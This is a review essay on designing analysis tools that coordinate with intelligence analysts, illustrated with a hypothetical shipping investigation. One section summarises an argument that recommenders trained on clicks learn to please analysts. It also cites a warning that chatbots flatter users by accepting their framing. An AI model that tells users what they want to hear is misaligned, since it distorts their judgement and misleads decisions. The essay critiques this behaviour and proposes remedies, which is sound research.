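
The version with the best total score did badly on when events would happen. It scored only 24% on timing, compared with 77% for unlabelled groups, and a warning of an attack is much less useful with the wrong date. Adding lines to join the documents in a timeline, the part of the workspace most like a story, didn't help either. Average correctness for the unlabelled groups fell slightly with the lines, from 65.2% to 62.6%, though with ten runs this could be chance.

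A current model might find the plot without help, but it would still need the workspace, or something like it, to take account of what the analyst has accepted, rejected or learned elsewhere.

### Letting people and programs add to one canvas

In *Space to Think*, the analyst makes the workspace and the model reads it. Cogni-sketch, an open-source program, lets both contribute to the workspace. In *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, Braines (2024) designed it around two requirements. A program should be able to explain what it contributes, and it should be "tellable", meaning that users can tell it new things as they work, such as a new rule to suit the situation.

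Braines tested Cogni-sketch with people who explored Twitter posts, collected information on a canvas and built a story from it. The canvas and story describe the events under study, while the log of participants' actions records the analysis. Braines sorted the logged actions into types of sensemaking and counted them in ten-minute periods. Participants completed the task and did several kinds of sensemaking at once, much as Kang and Stasko's students collected and analysed sources at the same time.

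People led the work in that experiment. Braines separately demonstrated how a program that identifies objects in images could add its findings to the canvas for people to use. The two tests show that both kinds of contribution are feasible, but not that people reach better conclusions when they share a canvas with a program.

A canvas that anyone can add to needs rules about what counts as shared. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes a private workspace with an AI agent for each person and a separate space for the team. When someone submits a finding, another agent records where it came from and who wrote it. A third agent evaluates the finding as a candidate instead of adding it automatically.

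This is an untested concept, but it would suit the shipping analyst. She could try out the theory that the company forged its customs papers, and her colleagues would not mistake it for an established fact. If she later submitted the theory, they could see whether it had come from her or from a program.

### Managers and abandoned hypotheses

Information that helps a colleague continue an analyst's work also helps a manager assess her. In one scenario in the 2024 paper on log summaries, a manager uses the cards to judge how thorough two employees have been, without asking them for a report or a meeting. Block and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it could be one if it leads to better training. But such reviews give analysts another reason to avoid searches that would look odd.

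The manager may also misread the cards. The five experts misjudged search style in eight of 20 cases, so a manager could easily criticise a systematic analyst for searching haphazardly. US intelligence agencies use search logs to check that staff follow data-handling rules, so they can't just stop logging. They can still limit who sees the summaries and forbid their use in performance reviews.

A short account also tends to leave out ideas the analyst gave up. Suppose she spends ten minutes of a three-hour session checking whether the company forged its invoices, finds that they match the bank's records, and drops the idea. The few documents she read about invoices add little weight to that segment, so its keywords are all about tankers. Her successor may repeat the work or assume the final theory was the only one she considered.

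A coverage view can also mislead him by showing that she has read 90% of the customs papers when she only looked through them for the tanker's name. The view makes it look as if she has already dealt with the papers, but he has to read them again if he wants to know whether they are forged.

Her report may not fill these gaps, since the students in the hand-off study often left parts of their investigation out of their written conclusions. Software that tries to infer her reasons from her actions will sometimes get them wrong. The most dependable method is for her to write a line when she drops a hypothesis, such as "Rejected forgery because the invoices match the bank's records." Writing these notes interrupts her work, and she is unlikely to do it often if she thinks her manager will count rejected ideas as wasted time.

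## How should a tool be designed to coordinate with an analyst?

A colleague can immediately use an analyst's note such as "Rejected forgery because the invoices match the bank's records", but a recommender must be designed to read the note, adjust its search and show the analyst that it has done so. Researchers have listed such requirements and developed a method for working them out from a particular task, as well as a way to test the result. Most of this work comes from aviation, robotics and health care, so applying it to analysts' tools is partly an inference.

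### Ten challenges

In 2004, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich set out ten challenges in making automation a team player. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) matched eight of them to three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. The other two concern how the parties plan and how much effort their coordination takes.

| Requirement | Challenges | A matching feature in the shipping tool |
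|---|---|---|
| Observability | Reveal status and intentions; interpret the other party's signals; help manage attention | A status line listing the ports searched, the ports that failed and the next search |
| Predictability | Enter a Basic Compact; model the other party's intentions and actions; be mutually predictable | A warning when the tool loses a data source, and a notice when its ranking method changes |
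| Directability | Accept direction; negotiate goals | Rules on which sources the tool may open, and a statement of purpose that the analyst can edit |
| Planning and cost | Plan collaboratively; control the cost of coordination | A search plan that she can change halfway, and questions that arrive in batches |

Observability has to work in both directions, so a search agent also needs information about the analyst. For example, when she leaves a record to phone a port, she could click a button marked "following this up elsewhere" so that the agent doesn't treat her inactivity as a lack of interest.

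Managing attention takes more than adding alarms. Most alarms go off when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and according to the 2004 paper, these tend to go off too early or too late. Suppose the shipping tool warns the analyst whenever a port has sent no records for 24 hours. A small port may have no traffic for a week, so she gets false alarms, while six hours without records from a busy port may already mean a fault. A limit based on each port's usual traffic would work better.

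The 2004 paper recommends making agents directable through policies, which are rules that limit what an agent may do and that people can change without rewriting its code. For example, the analyst could forbid the agent to open bank records without asking her. She could then rely on that part of its behaviour even if she couldn't understand the rest.

These requirements can conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues warned that making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable, and that people may then be reluctant to adapt to it. For example, a shipping tool that inferred the analyst's task, as the Active Data Environment does, might move customs papers to the bottom of the list after she opened five company registrations. The next morning she might see none on her screen and conclude that none had arrived.

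The warning rests on argument rather than experiment, but the mistake is easy to imagine with any recommender that learns from clicks. A designer could keep one list in a fixed order, such as by date, and adapt only a separate panel. The analyst would then have one list where she could correctly interpret a document's absence.

A tool that reported every search and asked about every doubt could also meet most of the challenges and still be unbearable to use. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the work requires.

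### Fourteen rules for displays

The ten challenges describe what a team player has to do, but a designer partway through a design needs something easier to check. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb to use alongside standard usability advice, grouped by five kinds of thinking that a team has to do.

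| Function | Rules | Example for the shipping tool |
|---|---|---|
| Event detection | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that events form visible patterns | Daily bars for each port, so that a port that stops reporting leaves a visible gap |
| Sensemaking | Match the display to the world's complexity and uncertainty; put data in context | A tanker's silent signal beside its earlier silences |
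| Adaptability | Interject no more forcefully than necessary; defer to people; let people vary their involvement | A suggested match that she can ignore, reject or take over |
| Perspective-shifting | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views | Selecting a ship on the map also marks it on the timeline |
| Coordination | Explain how the system works in general; explain the current output; show its mode and any change of mode; make its behaviour predictable; reveal where it is out of step with the world | The tool's estimate of a ship's position beside the reports it used and those it left out |

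The rule about interjecting comes with a scale of assertiveness. At the lowest level, a program does nothing. At successively higher levels, it displays information neutrally, highlights some of it, makes a recommendation, interrupts the user, blocks her work until she meets a condition, and acts without her. Jalaeian and colleagues put filtering on the same level as recommending, because a program that removes items has inferred what matters. A tool that shows the analyst 50 port records and hides 9,950 is therefore more assertive than one that lists all 10,000 and highlights 50. She can't read all 10,000 either way, but highlighting lets her see the records around the chosen ones.

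The paper uses the Boeing 737 Max to show why automation should defer to people. The plane's automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Under the same rule, designers should also help people break away from automation that has misled them. This matters more to an analyst than deference does, because she can override a recommender just by ignoring it. A tool might help her break away by displaying the best evidence against each of its suggestions.

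The rule about varying involvement applies to managers as much as to designers. If an agency buys an alert-ranking tool and then triples the number of alerts each analyst has to clear, analysts can no longer do the work without the tool, however many controls it has, but they are still responsible for the results.

The last coordination rule is the hardest to follow. It requires a display to convey how the system's interpretation differs from reality, even when the system cannot detect the difference. For instance, a self-driving car with mud on its sensors may register obstacles on a clear road. A display cannot flag an undetected error, but it can show the system's interpretation beside other information so that a person has a chance to notice the mismatch. If the shipping tool places a tanker in one port because of its broadcast position, it could also show a satellite image of the berth.

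The rules began with a review of 120 articles. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) first listed ten requirements for machines, which they called "partial and preliminary". Eight practitioners used this preliminary version to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised it. Thirteen other practitioners then each evaluated two technologies, scored every rule from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"), and commented on the wording. The researchers then revised the rules again.

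This process can show whether designers understand the rules and find them usable, but not whether people work better with tools that follow them. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation. One reason to test the rules one at a time is that two of them call for explanations, which have had mixed results in experiments.

### Working out who depends on whom

A designer can't tell from a general rule such as "make behaviour predictable" which behaviour matters. In coactive design, the method that Johnson and colleagues developed for robots, the designer starts from a particular task and works out where the parties depend on each other. The dependence is "hard" if one party can't do the work without the other, and "soft" if one party could manage alone but would do better with help. Remarks such as "It has started to rain" are help of the soft kind, which Johnson and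 colleagues say often distinguishes great teams from good ones.

The designer breaks the task into steps and identifies who could do each one and who could support them. Johnson and colleagues record the answers as colours in a table. For the party doing the step, green means able, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means not able enough, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means their help would make the work more efficient, yellow means it would make the work more reliable, orange means it is necessary, and red means they cannot help.

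The next table uses words instead of colours for one task in the shipping case, which is to find out whether the company controls any of the tankers in the port records.

| Step | If the tool does it | Analyst's support | If the analyst does it | Tool's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find relevant port records | Not fully reliable, since it misses some | More reliable if she samples the hidden records | Not able enough, since she can't read 10,000 | Necessary |
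| Match the ships' names | Not fully reliable with transliterated names | More reliable if she checks doubtful matches | Able, but slow | More efficient |
| Find the registered owner | Not able enough, since some registries only answer by phone | Necessary, since she has to phone them | Able | More efficient |
| Judge whether a shared address means control | Unable, since it has no information about the registration agent's clients | She has to do this step herself | Not fully reliable | More reliable if it counts the other firms there |

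The designer doesn't have to support every arrangement in the table. For example, he might have the tool match names and the analyst check the doubtful matches. That choice determines what each has to observe, predict and direct.

| | Analyst | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The name as the port wrote it, the tool's version, and the ship's number | Whether she confirmed a match, rejected it or left it undecided |
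| Predict | That the tool will ask about a doubtful match before discarding it | How many questions she will have time to answer |
| Direct | Correct a match and have the correction apply to later records | Draw her attention first to the matches that could change her conclusion |

According to this table, the tool should display the original spelling. A similarity score would meet none of the analyst's three needs, though a designer who started from "add an explanation" might well have displayed one.

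Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with an earlier robot by Terrence Fong that couldn't always determine whether an obstacle was passable. It sent a person a picture and a yes-or-no question, and made the decision itself if no answer came in time. The shipping tool could similarly send the analyst the question "Same ship?" But it has less reason to decide without an answer, because an unresolved name can stay in the list with a label, while a robot may have to keep moving.

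Solving one dependence often creates another. A blind person needs a guide dog to get around, and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, once the analyst can correct a name for all later records, one wrong correction can attach the wrong tanker to dozens of them. She then needs a list of past corrections and a way to undo them, which neither table includes. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask designers to repeat the analysis after each change.

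They used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The team first automated the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. The grasp often failed, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it for the robot. The team then let the operator see each upcoming movement, pause it, change it, repeat it or skip it.

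In the five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these sequences and let half of them run without intervening. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. Rarely used controls also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five runs would have failed without the other 1%, which controlled the joints individually. Similarly, someone who studied an analyst's clicks might wrongly conclude that she never needs the raw port files and remove the button that opens them.

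The team came first of 26 with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but nobody ran the same robot with a different design method, so the win may be due as much to good programming. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their table. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, turns this kind of analysis into a structure that software can run and demonstrates it with unmanned vehicles playing capture the flag. An analyst's task changes as she learns more, so a designer would have to revise the table more often than in a contest with fixed rules.

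### Manual, autonomous and collaborative modes

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has built a tool for comparing ways to share work between an analyst and software agents. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a scenario in which an unknown drone has appeared near a military site. The user has to work out whether the most likely explanation is preparations for an attack, espionage or a false alarm. This involves choosing sources, searching them, checking how reliable the results are, and linking the results to the hypotheses.

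In manual mode, the user collects and processes all the information herself, which is slow and tedious. In autonomous mode, the agents do this without her. They work much faster and may be more accurate, since they can cross-check more data than a person could. But she can't correct their mistakes, stop them from opening sensitive sources, or use her experience to steer them. In collaborative mode, she and the agents do the analysis together.

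A rule about which sources the agents may open would solve the problem of sensitive sources, but it wouldn't make the rest of the work collaborative. Steering is harder to provide in advance. If the shipping analyst learns by phone that a registration agent also works for hundreds of unrelated firms, she needs to redirect the search while it is running.

The autonomous mode also saves less effort than it seems. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a person using a highly autonomous system still has to monitor it in case she needs to take over, and that taking over requires a handover phase. An analyst who switches to manual mode halfway through needs to know what the agents have read, what they have ruled out and which searches they haven't finished.

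A single mode may not suit a whole investigation. In the shipping table, the tool can search the port records with little help, but it can't judge what a shared address means. The analyst might therefore want the autonomous mode for searching, the collaborative mode for matching names and the manual mode for judging the address. She would then need to see which mode applied to each step, or she might assume that someone had checked a match when nobody had.

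The agents in TNO's tool are simulated, and the 2021 paper reports no evaluation of the three modes. It contributes an environment for comparing them, which the researchers planned to do next.

### A recommender that learns to please

The designers of a tool that learns from its user have to decide what counts as feedback. Most recommenders learn from engagement, such as clicks, reading times and "likes". Stray (2023) argues in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* that this is dangerous in intelligence analysis because it can create a loop in which the program shows an analyst more of what she has clicked on, her reading affects her beliefs, and her beliefs affect what she clicks on next.

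Suppose half the records a tool shows a shipping analyst suggest that a company controls a tanker, and half suggest that it doesn't. She slightly favours the theory that it does, so she opens 60% of the records that support it and 40% of the others. Each day the tool sets the next day's mix to match the mix of records she opened. On the second day, 60% of the records support her theory, and after five updates 88% do.

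In this example, her belief has not changed. If reading one-sided records also makes her more certain, she will open even fewer of the others, and the mix will shift faster. The effect may also last, since Scientific American reports research suggesting that people may absorb an AI system's bias and carry it into decisions they make without the system.

The loop can also involve a whole office. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, and recommenders usually rank an item higher for others when one user clicks on it. A report that starts near the top by chance can therefore stay there, and several analysts may read it and think it is important. Stray expects known corrections to deal with this part of the problem, because engineers can estimate how often people would have clicked on an item in another position.

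Stray is more worried about a slower loop that runs through intelligence collection. Analysts help decide what their agencies look for. If the shipping analyst reads mostly about one tanker, she may ask for satellite images of that tanker's terminal, and next month the archive will contain even more about it. He compares this to Paul Pillar's account of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pillar wrote that policymakers kept urging the agencies to look under particular rocks, until the volume of reporting made whatever lay there seem a bigger part of the problem than it was.

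The article's title overstates its evidence. Recommenders narrow what people read in simulations, but the simulations typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have seen. Evidence from real systems is mixed, since polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others when studies paid people to stay off social media. None of these studies tested intelligence analysts, and Stray gives no example of a recommender that lied to an analyst. He argues that rewarding a program for clicks does not steer it towards true and useful reports over ones that merely attract clicks, and that more capable programs will find more ways to attract them.

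One remedy Stray considers is to give analysts controls for requesting a wider range of sources or evidence against their theory. But few people adjust such settings, and an analyst whose views have drifted may not realise that she needs to. Programs can also add variety automatically, but they usually measure it by how much the documents' content differs, so ten records about ten different ports would count as varied even if all ten supported the same theory.

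Stray's preferred remedy is to have people rate the quality of a sample of the tool's recommendations. They could use an existing scale, such as the IC Rating Scale, which assesses intelligence reports against the ODNI's analytic standards. An agency could compare the ratings before and after a software change. It could also train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions to help rank recommendations, much as YouTube and Facebook already do with user surveys.

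For example, the tool might predict a 60% chance that the analyst will open one record and a 40% chance that she will open another, and rank them in that order. If it also predicts quality ratings of 50% and 90% and weights both predictions equally, the scores become 55% and 65%, and the order reverses. The analyst benefits from the raters' work even though nobody has rated either record.

Good ratings are expensive, and Stray leaves open who would provide them. He also notes that they can make a tool at best as unbiased as a careful human analyst. Raters from the same office may share the analyst's favourite theory, so an agency could use raters who don't know which theory that is. They should probably rate whole lists as well as single records, because a list can leave out all the evidence against the theory even if every record in it is sound.

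Conversational tools may please their users more directly, by accepting how they frame a question. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns researchers that a less flattering tone won't fix this, and that an instruction such as "challenge my assumptions" can produce only a paragraph of mild caveats. It recommends asking the question first, then revealing one's preferred answer and having the model explain whether and why its analysis changes. The shipping analyst could do this with any chatbot today. But if the tool can read her notes, it already has her preferred answer, so a designer would have to let her hide the notes for the first question.

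### Testing the pair

Even a tool with highly rated recommendations may not improve an analyst's judgements, so an agency also has to test the two together and compare the result with each working alone. Suppose the analyst alone is right in 70% of cases, the tool alone in 80%, and the two together in 76%. The vendor can truthfully claim that the tool improves the analyst's work, even though the pair is less accurate than the tool alone.

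A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They tended to do worse on decisions and better when the task was to create something. The experiments used older systems, so the average is weak evidence of how an analyst would do with a current one, but it is still worth comparing the combination with the better of the two alone.

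Asking users whether a tool helps is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Coding tools have changed a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but an agency that relies on satisfaction surveys could misjudge its tools in the same way.

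In joint activity testing, Morey and his colleagues at Ohio State University give people and a machine a series of cases that range from easy to hard, and measure how well the people and machine do together at each level. The university's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that advertises the method for licensing, says the method reveals brittleness, meaning a collapse in performance when a case becomes difficult. The following invented figures show why an average can hide such a collapse.

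| Cases | Analyst alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: complete records, English names | 80% right | 85% | 97% |
| Medium: some transliterated names | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| Hard: an owner who broadcasts false positions | 60% | 62% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The two tools have the same average, but with tool B the analyst does far worse on hard cases than she would alone. Tool B might look better in an ordinary trial, because most everyday cases are easy. If 80% were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, she would be right about 93% of the time with tool B and 83% with tool A. But the hard cases may include the company that is trying to deceive her. An agency that saw the whole table could still buy tool B, provided it could recognise the hard cases and have analysts work on them without the tool.

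The method grew out of research on plotting performance against difficulty. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page from CSEL, the Ohio State laboratory behind the method, lists a 2020 paper by Morey and others on how to analyse such plots. It also describes a 2021 poster on the method's use in four domains.

The largest test described here comes from health care. Morey and colleagues report in AI Frontiers that 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They used an AI early-warning tool in four configurations, one without AI assistance. The researchers report that AI led people to perform slightly better in some cases and much worse in others. They also found that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from an AI system's mistakes.

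This result matters for tools that make recommendations, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for analysts. Nearly all the participants were students, and a patient's record usually shows within days whether a warning was right. To measure the effect on analysts, an agency would need old cases with known answers, such as a company whose ownership later came out in court. It would also have to reduce each case to a decision that takes minutes, because it could never get hundreds of analysts to repeat a three-week investigation.

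Someone also has to choose the hard test cases. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls for testing in unusual situations beyond an AI system's limits, but notes that these are rare and hard to anticipate. For example, testing a tool with false ship positions doesn't show how it will perform when owners start forging registry entries. Testers could ask a separate group to invent ways to fool the tool, and add new cases whenever an analyst finds a mistake in real work.

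Even good tests are hard to compare now. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, complain that the field has many methods but no agreed requirements for effective research. The Ohio State researchers are well placed to help because Morey and Rayo worked on both the fourteen display rules and the testing method. They could build two versions of a tool that differ in one rule, such as whether the display shows the data the tool left out, and compare how people perform with each as the cases get harder.
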